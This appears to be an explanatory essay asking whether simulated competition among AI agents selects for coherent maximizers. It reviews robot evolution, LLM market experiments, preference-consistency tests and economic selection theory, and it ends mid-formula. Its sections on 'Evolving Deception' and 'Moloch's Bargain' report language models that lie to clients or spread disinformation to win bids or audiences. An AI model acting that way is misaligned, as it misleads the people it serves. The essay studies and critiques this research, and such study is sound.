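# Do simulated selection experiments predict how real AI agents will compete?

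## What is a simulated selection experiment, and when does its result hold elsewhere?

A simulated selection experiment is a computer experiment in which artificial agents vary, pass on their traits, and stay in the population or drop out depending on how well they perform. Roboticists have run such experiments since the early 1990s, partly to evolve controllers for small robots and partly to test ideas about evolution. Researchers have since run them with language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), agents with different written instructions compete in a toy market.

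Companies now deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and those agents compete for customers and resources. Some people expect this competition to favour coherent maximizers, agents that consistently pursue one stable goal. Simulated populations may offer an easy way to test that prediction, depending on how selection works in the simulation and how closely selection in a real economy resembles it.

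### Selection in a population

Selection is change in the make-up of a population because some variants survive or spread more often than others. The most cited summary of its conditions comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes the core of such summaries as variation (individuals differ), heredity (new individuals resemble the ones they came from) and fitness differences (some variants survive or multiply better than others). If all the agents are identical, there are no variants to select among, and if offspring don't resemble their parents, the traits that made an agent successful aren't passed on.

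The third condition is easy to misread because some variants will always leave more copies than others, if only by luck. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out, that difference alone doesn't show that the trait caused it. Biologists call change by chance alone drift, and it is strongest in small populations. To tell drift from selection, an experimenter can add a neutral control, a run with the same copying and variation but with random removal. A trend that also appears in the control needs some explanation other than selection, such as luck or a copying step that tends to push traits one way.

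*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes the usual experimental loop, and its simplest case shows every step.

1. The researchers create a population of 80 two-wheeled robots. Each has eight distance sensors, which feed a small neural network that drives the wheels. A string of bits, the robot's genome, sets the strength of the network's connections. The first genomes are random, so the first robots move at random.
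2. Each robot drives around a looping maze and receives a score. The score comes from a fitness function, the rule that turns an agent's behaviour into its chance of surviving or leaving copies. Here the rule rewards efficient movement through the maze.
3. The genomes of the highest scorers go into the next generation and the others disappear.
4. The copying step pairs and recombines the chosen genomes, with a few random mutations.
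5. The new robots enter the maze, and the cycle repeats.

In fewer than 100 generations, most of the robots could drive without collisions. The best ones had also developed two habits that nobody had asked for. They drove with the side that held six of their eight sensors in front, although the fitness function did not specify a direction. They also drove at about half their top speed, even after another hundred generations, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and a faster robot detected walls too late. The outcome depended on the score, the robot's body and the maze together, which illustrates why it is hard to generalize from these experiments. With quicker sensors, for example, the winning speed would presumably have been different.

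None of these robots learned anything, because each one's network stayed fixed for life. A population can still improve without learning, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 in 100 agents have some trait, and agents with it leave 10% more copies per round than those without. After 25 rounds about 55% of the population has the trait, and after 50 rounds about 93%, though no agent ever changed its behaviour. In learning, a single agent changes its own behaviour in response to feedback, which it can do without rivals. Both processes may well occur together in deployed AI systems, but evidence that one is happening doesn't show that the other is.

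Selection also differs from a designer's optimization, in which an engineer changes an agent to serve an objective. The experimental loop falls between the two, because its mutations are blind but a person wrote the fitness function. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, concludes that such experiments model artificial selection, as when farmers choose which cattle to breed, and describes the loop as "robot husbandry". In the wild, no one chooses, and the only criterion is success in reproducing. In an economy, buyers choose, but no single person sets the criterion for success.

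### Coherent maximizers and shard-like agents

A coherent maximizer is an agent whose choices all fit the pursuit of one stable goal. Formally, it maximizes expected utility, which requires its preferences to be complete and transitive. Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory and can choose a cheap supplier, a reliable one or a fast one. Its preferences are complete if, for any two suppliers, it either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity means, for example, that if it prefers the cheap supplier to the reliable one and the reliable one to the fast one, it also prefers the cheap one to the fast one. An agent that meets both conditions can rank all the suppliers in a single consistent order, with ties allowed.

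Expected utility extends the ranking to risky choices by assigning a number to each option. Suppose the cheap supplier is worth 10 to the agent, the reliable one 6 and the fast one 0. A deal that delivers the cheap supplier with probability 0.5 and the fast one otherwise is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent sticks with the reliable supplier. If the probability of getting the cheap supplier rises to 0.7, the deal is worth 7 and the agent takes it. A coherent maximizer chooses as if it did this calculation every time with the same numbers. Completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee that such numbers exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also requires continuity and independence, two conditions on how the agent ranks gambles. The definition allows any goal, such as profit or punctual deliveries.

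A shard-like agent acts on several context-dependent drives that need not add up to one consistent goal. The name comes from shard theory, a research programme of the early 2020s about how training forms an agent's values. The theory holds that past rewards leave behind many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active only in certain situations. For example, a shard-like buyer might have a drive to save money that is triggered by a price list, a drive to avoid faults triggered by a repair log, and a drive to hurry triggered by a deadline. It would then pick a cheap option over a reliable one when it sees a price list, a reliable option over a fast one when it sees a repair log, and a fast option over a cheap one when it faces a deadline, so its choices form a cycle.

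The classic argument that competition would turn agents with circular preferences into consistent ones is that circular preferences cost money. A trader who notices the pattern can charge the buyer a dollar to swap the fast supplier for the reliable one, another to swap reliable for cheap, and a third to swap cheap for fast. The buyer ends up with its original supplier and three dollars less. If this happens often enough, the buyer goes out of business, while a consistent rival keeps its money and takes over the customers. Even without a trader, an agent wastes resources if its conflicting drives make it keep undoing its own work. Economists have an older, related argument called the market selection hypothesis, which holds that markets shift wealth towards rational decision-makers and drive out the rest.

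Shard theorists make a separate argument about drives within a single agent. A drive that plans ahead can steer the agent away from situations that would set off the agent's other drives. Those drives then get less reinforcement and weaken, so the planning drive comes to control the agent. This may be true, but an experiment on a population of fixed agents can't test it, because the argument depends on the agent learning.

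The money-pump argument also has gaps. An agent with circular preferences loses money only if someone finds the circle and can offer each trade in the right context. A buyer that never switches suppliers mid-contract is safe, however inconsistent its drives are. Keeping one consistent ranking over everything may also take more computation than following a few narrow rules. Selection favors whatever scores well in the current environment, regardless of mechanism. The maze robots drove well with only eight input neurons and two output neurons, which leaves little room for an explicit goal.

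In another experiment, Floreano and Keller bred predator robots against prey robots. For a time, the predators became so good at the chase that they lost the ability to avoid walls. They nearly always caught the prey before they could hit a wall, so wall avoidance hardly affected their scores. Similarly, consistency across situations could fail to evolve, or could be lost, if a population never meets the situations in which inconsistency hurts. Whether competition produces maximizers therefore depends partly on the environment, and a simulation's environment differs from an economy's.

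### Three strengths of claim

External validity is the extent to which a result found in one setting holds in another. The setting to be predicted is called the target, which here is an economy where deployed AI agents compete. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) quotes the methodologists Campbell and Stanley, who asked in 1963 to which populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables an effect can be generalized. A simulated selection experiment can differ from its target in each of these. The agents may be of a different kind, the market may work differently, the selection pressure may fall on a different trait, and a test for coherence in a toy world may not measure what matters in a real one.

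How much this matters depends on the strength of the claim being made. The most modest claim is that an effect can occur. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on this ground in 1983, arguing that their findings can be interesting because they show what can happen, even if it rarely does. One well-controlled run in which blind competition produces coherent agents is enough to refute the claim that it never could. But that run provides almost no evidence about how often to expect the effect outside the simulation.

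A claim about direction, such as "competition makes agents more coherent", is stronger. *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (Slough and Tyson, 2025) uses the term sign-congruent external validity for when a mechanism produces effects of the same sign in different settings. A claim about size, such as "most trading agents will be close to maximizers within ten years", is stronger still, and this example also specifies a speed. The paper's term for transfer in size is exact external validity, which requires the same effect in both settings under an otherwise identical experiment. A result that transfers in size also transfers in direction, but the reverse doesn't follow.

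More simulations would not necessarily settle the matter. Slough and Tyson point out that two studies can disagree because the mechanism works differently in the two settings, or because the researchers compared different things or measured them differently. Adding studies averages out random noise, but it magnifies the discrepancies that come from mismatched designs. If one simulation compares selection with a neutral control, another compares it with the starting population, and each uses its own test for coherence, then agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

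### Carrying a number across

Pearl and Bareinboim work out when a researcher may carry an effect from one population to another, and how. In their first example a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the answer for New York is the Los Angeles result, reweighted by New York's ages:

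`P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)`

Here `P` stands for probabilities where the experiment took place, and `P*` for probabilities in the target. `y` is the outcome, and `do(x)` means that someone imposes the treatment `x` instead of observing who takes it. `z` is the feature on which the two places differ, in this case age. The formula multiplies the experiment's result for each value of `z` by how common that value is in the target, then adds up the products.

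Suppose, as an invented example, that an experiment selects for cheap agents, and accuracy suffers because thorough work costs more. In simulated markets where nobody checks the answers, accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. Where buyers check, wrong answers lose the sale and accuracy doesn't fall. In the real economy, buyers check 80% of the work. Applying the formula with and without selection, and taking the difference, gives a predicted fall of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6 points. Someone who had seen only the unchecked market would have predicted a fall five times as large, and would have wrongly expected accuracy to fall even where buyers check.

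The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on its assumptions. One is that 30 and 0 also apply in the real economy, so that nothing else about real markets changes how selection acts on checked or unchecked work. This can fail when `z` is only a stand-in for the feature that matters. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, `z` is language skill instead of age. Language skill doesn't influence the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a different age than Angelenos, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill will probably differ in age and respond differently to the treatment. Someone who sorted AI markets by industry, as a rough guide to who checks the work, could make the same mistake.

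The simple formula also assumes that the treatment doesn't change `z`, but in the invented economy it might. Buyers who run into wrong answers might start to check more, and if the checked share rises from 80% to 95%, the predicted fall shrinks to 1.5 points. Sellers of cheap, careless agents might instead seek out customers who don't check, and if the checked share drops to 60%, the predicted fall doubles to 12 points. The right weights are the shares after selection has had its effect, which are much harder to know in advance than today's shares.

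The most basic requirement is that the researcher knows which difference matters and that the experiment has sampled it. If no simulated market checked answers, there is no result for checked work to include in the sum. Repeating the experiment in the same markets doesn't help. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows this with trials of microcredit, small loans to poor households. The paper uses six countries to predict the effect in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and describes the lending environments with nine terms built from features such as interest rates and loan sizes. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of those terms remain undetermined. More households in the same six countries would make each country's result more precise without adding a comparison.

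Their reasoning also applies to simulations. In another invented example, suppose accuracy falls by 30 points in a simulated market with neither checking nor customer reviews, and doesn't fall in one with both. The target market has checking but no reviews. Even if the two safeguards' effects simply add up and neither does harm, the predicted fall could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points, because the experiments don't show how much each safeguard contributes. Simulating a third market with checking alone would settle this, but rerunning the first two wouldn't, even a thousand times. Unlike development economists, researchers who use simulations can build the missing market in an afternoon, but only if they realize that the feature matters.

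Features that vary little from one simulation to the next are the hardest to correct for. Winfield lists several in evolutionary robotics, including sparse test arenas, small populations and few generations. One team he discusses bred swimming robots to study how fish acquired vertebrae, using a population of three over ten generations. He thinks a model like that can show how a backbone improves but not how one first evolves. For competition among AI agents, five such features need examination: a fixed fitness function, short runs, small populations, the absence of open-endedness, and an environment that the designer chose. Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new kinds of agents, strategies and niches.

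## What have the experiments found about selection for maximizers?

Competition in simulated populations has made AI agents more accurate, less accurate, more generous and more selfish, depending on what the researchers rewarded and which language model they used. Nobody has shown that it makes them coherent maximizers, mainly because, as of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have let language-model agents evolve under competition and then tested whether their preferences were consistent. The existing studies recorded scores and behaviour. They are still useful because some of them make it possible to separate the effects of selection from those of other processes.

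### Selection on written instructions

The cleanest case is the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated. Its 20 agents all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, the instructions that the model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent gets the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer it submits. If its balance drops below zero, it goes bankrupt and leaves the population. To replace it, the program picks a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and has Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The rewrite request mentions neither profit nor the market.

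The researchers ran two versions of the market, ten times each. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units and length is free. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent pays one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The first agents lost units at about the same rate in both markets. An agent in the accuracy market breaks even if it is right 80% of the time. The first agents were right 37% of the time, so they lost about 215 units a round on average. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents used 309 on average, so they lost about 209 units a round. At these rates, an average first agent goes bankrupt in the fifth round of either market.

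By the last round, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market where errors cost money and fallen from 37% to 10% in the market where tokens cost money. Token use rose from 312 to 443 in the accuracy market and fell from 309 to 160 in the token market. The prompts that survived into late rounds of the accuracy market contain lines like "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market contain "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". A model that can't write out its steps is bad at multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents in the token market gained nothing from being wrong. Accuracy fell there because it was a correlated trait, linked to the token use that was under selection. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82.

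The neutral control complicates this. It had no money, two random agents left each round, and random survivors became parents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, and token use from 310 to 383. Neither change is statistically significant (the adjusted p-values are 0.117 and 0.129), but this is only weak evidence that there was no effect, because a 29-point rise is large and ten runs can easily miss a real effect. If the effect is real, the likely explanation is mutation bias, a bias in the copying step. The original prompt was only two sentences long, so a language model that has to vary it will probably add to it, and longer instructions may well lead to more careful work. Pilgrim and colleagues note that both trends point towards more elaboration, and say they can't rule out some bias.

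The choice of comparison changes which market seems to have affected accuracy more. Compared with the first round, accuracy changed by 57 points under the fines and 27 under the token charge. Compared with the control's last round, it differed by 27 points under the fines and 57 under the token charge. Selection and mutation may have changed accuracy in the same direction in the accuracy market, whereas selection worked against mutation in the token market. The control replaced two agents a round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the accuracy market, so its prompts were rewritten more and it probably overstates the effect of mutation there. It closely matches the token market, which had 1.99 replacements a round. After these comparisons, Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which they could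 not distinguish from the rise in the control.

Ancestry is also evidence of strong selection in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. The average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so selection was probably incomplete.

This is good evidence that selection can change a population of AI agents, but it is very little evidence about maximizers. Nobody told the agents the payment rule, and they had no memory and received no feedback, so they had no way to pursue profit, even though the population shifted as if someone were pursuing it. An agent with the instruction "Silence is mandatory" keeps its answers short because it is following that instruction. One test would be to move it to the accuracy market and explain the new rule. An agent that cares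 about profit would start to show its working, while one that only follows its prompt would keep its answers short and go bankrupt.

Any agent that does the same thing every time can be described as maximizing that behavior, just as the silent agent can be described as maximizing silence. Calling an agent a coherent maximizer is informative only if it faces several situations in which its drives could conflict, and these agents faced one kind of problem in one kind of market.

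### Selection mixed with deliberate revision

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an earlier experiment with models that are now outdated. Twelve agents play a donor game. Each starts with 10 units, and in each of 12 rounds they are paired as donor and recipient. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so everyone gains if everyone gives, but a donor does better in the short run by keeping its units. Donors see how much the recipient gave in its previous turn as donor, and a little about how the agent it was paired with then had behaved, so a reputation for generosity can benefit a donor later. The richest six agents survive the game. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and adapt the strategies into their own. The cycle runs for ten generations.

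The outcome depended on the base model. Over five runs each, average final resources grew across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable growth with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined slightly with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two runs, where agents initially gave 44% and 47% of their resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society can't recover if its initial generosity is below some threshold, which is plausible but rests on five runs.

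Selection was only one influence on the agents' behavior. The agents knew that their goal was to end up with as many units as possible and that only the best half would survive, so they could strategize. New agents also deliberately revised the advice. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this revision may have had a bias of its own. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. If that is a general tendency, giving could increase in a Claude population even if survival were random. They suggest testing this by comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population, but they did not do so, and the experiment has no neutral control. There is also some sign of selection. In the best Claude run, the more generous agents tended to survive in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o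 run.

The evolved strategies also don't look much like the work of an efficient optimizer. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation weights three earlier donations at 76%, 19% and 5%, adds a random adjustment, and raises all donations by 7% in the last 14% of rounds. The last rule never takes effect because the agents don't know how many rounds there are. Selection can't remove a rule that has no effect, just as it can't remove a harmless inconsistency.

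Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoid the problem of a biased rewriter. They first had three language models write 9,216 strategies for three games as computer code, half under instructions to act for the group ("Collective") and half under instructions to act for themselves ("Selfish"). In the evolutionary part, each of 512 simulated users has a model and an attitude. The users play in groups, and each then looks at one random peer. The chance that user `i` copies user `j` depends on their payoffs `π`:

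`p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (π_j − π_i)))`

Payoffs range from 0 to 1, and `β`, the strength of selection, is 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer who earned 0.2 more about 55% of the time. This preference for more successful peers is weak, but its effect accumulates over 2,000 generations. Mutation occasionally changes a user's model or attitude at random, so it can't favour selfishness.

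In 100 runs per setting, Selfish users made up 81% to 91% of the population by the end when groups had 64 players. In groups of four, the Collective share was 40% in one game and 56% in another, but only 18% in the third. The group's total payoff, scaled from 0% for the worst possible to 100% for the best, was 4% to 23% in the large groups and 57% to 91% in the small ones.

One of the three games, the public goods game, comes closer than anything above to showing selection for maximizing behaviour. Each unit a player contributes is doubled and split equally, so the player gets back half a unit in a group of four and only about 3% of one in a group of 64. Keeping the unit always leaves the player with more. In groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish strategies spread to 65% of users, and a group made up of them contributes almost nothing, as agents that cared only about their own payoffs would.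 But each strategy is a fixed program for one game, and "Selfish" describes the instruction behind it. The experiment doesn't test whether the model that wrote the program would pursue the same aim in another setting. Even within the three games, no single model won everywhere.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) also combines selection with revision. Its agents work on a task together and pay one another. Each agent has a fixed bid, one prompt that determines when it wakes up and another that determines what it does. The highest bidder among the awake agents acts, collects any resulting reward and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent therefore profits if it leaves the work in a state that others will pay to continue. All agents pay rent, and those whose wealth drops below zero leave. The system replaces them with altered copies of rich agents and with new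 versions of bankrupt ones, whose prompts are rewritten to try to correct what went wrong.

In the best run, a population of agents based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. A single agent without the restrictions that Qi and colleagues placed on the population scored 51.9%, which was higher than the population's average of 43.9% across runs. On a benchmark of financial research questions, the population averaged 52.5% and the single agent 45.0%. The population's average on this benchmark fell to 33.5% when the researchers turned off the copying of rich agents, and to 26.0% when they turned off the repair of bankrupt ones. Deliberate repair therefore seems to have contributed at least as much as copying the winners.

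They also tested whether a generalist would take over by adding an agent with access to all the tools to a population of specialists with one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly about a third of the way through the 30 training tasks and then shrank back to a single copy, while two specialist populations grew to between five and eight agents. This is mild evidence against the idea that competition always ends with one all-purpose agent. Treated as a single agent, the whole economy even looks shard-like, since each part acts only when its own conditions occur. But the number of tools an agent can use has no direct connection with its coherence, and a specialist can have perfectly consistent preferences.

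### Revision and training without selection among agents

Some of the most cited results on competition and bad behaviour involve no selection among agents. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile of what it can do. A client, played by GPT-4o, chooses a winner from the bidders' statements alone, and an auditor, also GPT-4o, compares the statements with the profiles. After a session, the bidder reviews what happened, draws a lesson and rewrites its own instructions. No bidder is removed or copied, and the rewriting happens only once, so "evolution" in the paper means that an individual bidder revises its own instructions.

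The six models won far more often after the rewrite. When the instructions didn't mention deception, their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. Deception increased less, because it was already common. The share of sessions with at least one false statement rose from 84–94% to 90–98%. The share of turns with a false statement rose more clearly, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives can't displace it once most of a population uses it, but a single rewrite by a single agent can't test that claim.

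Some bidders revised their instructions under guidance to be honest, and they could also win. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract this way. But by the auditor's count, it and another model made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, in a smaller share of their turns, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. "Honest" therefore seems to describe the guidance better than the behaviour. Ying and colleagues also tested strategies from one scenario in nine new ones. Two models with deception-guided strategies won every new contract, while one model's honesty-guided strategy won 67%. This shows that a tactic can transfer across contexts, but because the aim was always to win a bid, it doesn't establish whether the agent has one goal.

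In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers then adjusted the model's weights so that its writing became more like the winning messages. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought. The selection was among outputs, because the losing message was discarded while the model that wrote both was kept.

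Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The clearest case is Qwen on social media. With the second method, its win rate against the untrained version was 7.5 points above an even split, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% as its win rate improved. In the sales task, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% under the first method, although its win rate hardly changed. The paper's abstract pairs some gains and harms that come from different methods or models, so its headline figures overstate how closely the two are linked. For Llama's sales pitches, the first method gave a gain of 6.3 points with 6% more misrepresentation, and the second gave 5.9 points with 14% more.

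El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones. A model trained on messages picked at random from each pair would be closer to a neutral control. If harmful content also rose in that model, training on the model's own writing would explain the rise better than the audience's preferences would. The gain in persuasion does seem real, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

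Engineers were combining training with competition well before language-model agents became common. In population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, many copies of a neural network learn in parallel with different settings. Periodically, copies that are doing badly adopt the weights and settings of better ones, then vary the settings slightly. This favours whatever improves performance soon. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, learned in a league where success meant winning matches of that one game. Its main agents trained to beat the whole league, "exploiter" agents trained to find weaknesses, and frozen copies of earlier players stayed on as opponents. The league was mostly training, with little selection, because old players stayed and active ones improved by reinforcement learning. More recent systems copy and vary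 successful text. Pilgrim and colleagues point to PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve prompts towards a score that the user specifies. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) does something similar with computer programs.

### How a test of coherence works

All these studies measured agents' performance or behavior (accuracy, token use, wealth, wins, false statements). Other researchers do measure how consistent preferences are, but in ordinary models that have not been through a simulated competition. They usually ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the numbers fit the choices as closely as possible. They then check whether those numbers predict choices left out of the fit. If they do, a single ranking describes the model's choices well.

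By this standard, language models do well. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that they have coherent preferences, and also examines whether they follow the expected-utility rule for uncertain outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted numbers predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a consistent ranking in a questionnaire is weak evidence about what an agent will work for.

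Whether models appear consistent also depends on the kind of consistency tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models rarely choose in cycles, but treats it as a separate question whether they ignore features that should make no economic difference. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for amounts instead of rankings, such as how much a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. In all six models, they found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Both results can be right, because a model might always rank a direct flight above one with a stop, yet value the difference at $80 in one question and $200 in another. Ford and colleagues also tested models' judgments of what a person wants, which may be less consistent than the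 models' own choices.

The word "coherence" sometimes means something else again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, which is being wrong in the same way each time, and variance, which is being wrong in different ways:

`error = bias² + variance`

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. If a model's squared bias is 9 and its variance is 1, its error-incoherence is 10%. If the figures are reversed, it is 90%. A model that always makes the same mistake counts as perfectly coherent by this measure, whatever its preferences are. A finding that competition reduces error-incoherence would therefore fit the idea that competition produces maximizers, but would not show that it does.

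*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating consistency tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. Transitivity, one such test, is a low bar. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) mentions an experiment in which fruit flies passed it when choosing mates.

### Evolved agents with preferences on record

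The nearest thing to the missing experiment comes from research on risk, with agents much simpler than language models. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, evolved agents that learn by trial and error which of two gambles to take. After each reward `R`, an agent updates its estimate `V` of the gamble it chose:

`V_new = V + α × (R − V)`

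The learning rate `α` sets how far the agent moves its estimate toward the reward it receives. At a rate of 0.5, a reward of 20 raises an estimate of 10 to 15. Each agent inherits one rate for rewards above its estimate (good surprises) and another for rewards below it (bad surprises). An agent that reacts more strongly to bad surprises soon gives up on risky gambles, while one that reacts more strongly to good surprises keeps taking them.

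After 5,000 generations, almost all agents in each of the 70 tasks learned to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. When the two gambles had the same average payoff, the agents evolved on several tasks tended to avoid risk when they stood to gain and to seek it when they stood to lose, as prospect theory describes in people. A maximizer of expected value would have been indifferent. The pattern was a side effect of a learning rule that selection had shaped to work well when the choice affected the average payoff. It isn't necessarily incoherent, since a single utility function with the right curve could produce it. But the experiment shows how an agent can look like a maximizer of expected value in the situations that selection acted on and behave differently outside them.

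Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, instead specified the agents' preferences in advance. Their 15 types of agent combined three attitudes to risk with five ways of weighing probabilities, and types that earned more left more copies. In 10,000 simulated environments, only two types lasted. Both weighed probabilities accurately, as expected-utility theory requires, but one was neutral about risk and the other sought it. This gives the prediction some support, since every type that distorted probabilities died out. But the risk-averse type that weighed them accurately also died out, so coherence wasn't enough to survive.

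Of the two surviving types, the risk-neutral one, which maximizes the average payoff, came to dominate when there was little randomness in the agents' choices, while the risk-seeking one dominated when there was a lot. Risk-seekers probably did better with more randomness because they exaggerate large rewards in this model, which widens the perceived gap between a better and a worse option and makes a random error less likely to change the choice. When Wu and Pulcu let 1,000 randomly drawn types compete, risk-seekers generally won. Selection in this setting thus often favored agents with distorted values over agents that valued rewards correctly. Because the agents' preferences were fixed from the start, the simulation can show which preferences win but not whether selection would make an inconsistent agent consistent.

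A direct test with language models would need little new experimental setup. Researchers could take the first agents from a market like that of Pilgrim and colleagues, the last agents from each version and the last agents from the neutral control, and give them all the same choices between outcomes, some about arithmetic and some about other matters. They would need to test the first agents because a modern model may pass most of the tests before any selection. They would need the control because repeatedly rewriting a prompt could itself make choices more or less consistent. The results might not support the maximizer prediction. Forbidding a model to reason in writing could make its choices more erratic as well as its arithmetic worse, in which case a market that selects for cheap agents would make them less coherent.

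## Does economic theory say that markets select for maximizers?

Economists have argued since 1950 about whether competition eliminates everyone except maximizers. Their models support the narrower claim that selection, where it works well, favors accurate beliefs, patience and fast growth of wealth. An agent can have these traits without having a consistent goal, and a coherent maximizer can lack all of them.

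### Survival without a maximizer

Textbook economics treats firms as if they maximized profit. Critics objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian accepted the objection and showed how much of the theory holds without maximizing managers.

Under uncertainty, he argued, a manager can't simply "maximize profit", because each option has a range of possible profits. If one option has the higher average and another the narrower range, neither is the maximum. The market still selects among firms, because those that make losses disappear and those that make profits stay open, whether through calculation, habit or luck. A firm only has to beat its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody runs hard.

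Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the stations move to another road, different travellers get through, even though nobody has changed course. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict which travellers will get through without assuming that any of them is looking for petrol.

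He also warns against inferring skill from long survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm's surviving for a hundred years is weak evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started out.

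Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, arguing that businesses acting as if they were maximizing returns prosper and expand, while the rest lose resources. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes his conclusion that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximization.

The difference between Alchian's version and Friedman's matters when conditions change. A real maximizer would adjust as soon as it learned of the change, but a firm that merely happened to suit the old conditions would fail, like the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market that are prompted to stay silent. Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should model the selection itself, since it may lead to maximization only in certain circumstances.

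### How a market moves wealth

Blume and Easley have done this for asset markets, and they coined the term "market selection hypothesis". Their simplest model works as follows.

1. In each period, either event A or event B happens. Suppose that A has a true probability of 0.6, whatever happened before.
2. Traders can buy one security that pays 1 if A happens and another that pays 1 if B happens. Economists call such a market complete, because traders can bet on every possible outcome separately.
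3. Each trader consumes part of its wealth and invests the rest. The invested share equals its discount factor, a measure of patience, so a trader with a discount factor of 0.95 invests 95%. It divides this money according to its beliefs. If it thinks that A has a probability of 0.6, it puts 60% on A.
4. Prices adjust until supply meets demand. The price of the A security comes out as the average of the traders' beliefs about A, weighted by their wealth.
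5. A or B happens, the winning security pays, and the next period begins.

Suppose two traders are equally rich and equally patient. One correctly believes A has a probability of 0.6, and the other believes it is 0.5, so the price of A is 0.55. If A happens, the accurate trader gets back 0.6/0.55 = 1.09 for each unit it invested, and the other gets 0.91. If B happens instead, the accurate trader gets 0.89 and the other gets 1.11. The accurate trader's wealth relative to its rival's rises by 20% each time A happens and falls by 20% each time B happens.

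For any two traders `i` and `j` who bet this way, the ratio of their wealth shares `r` after `t` periods is:

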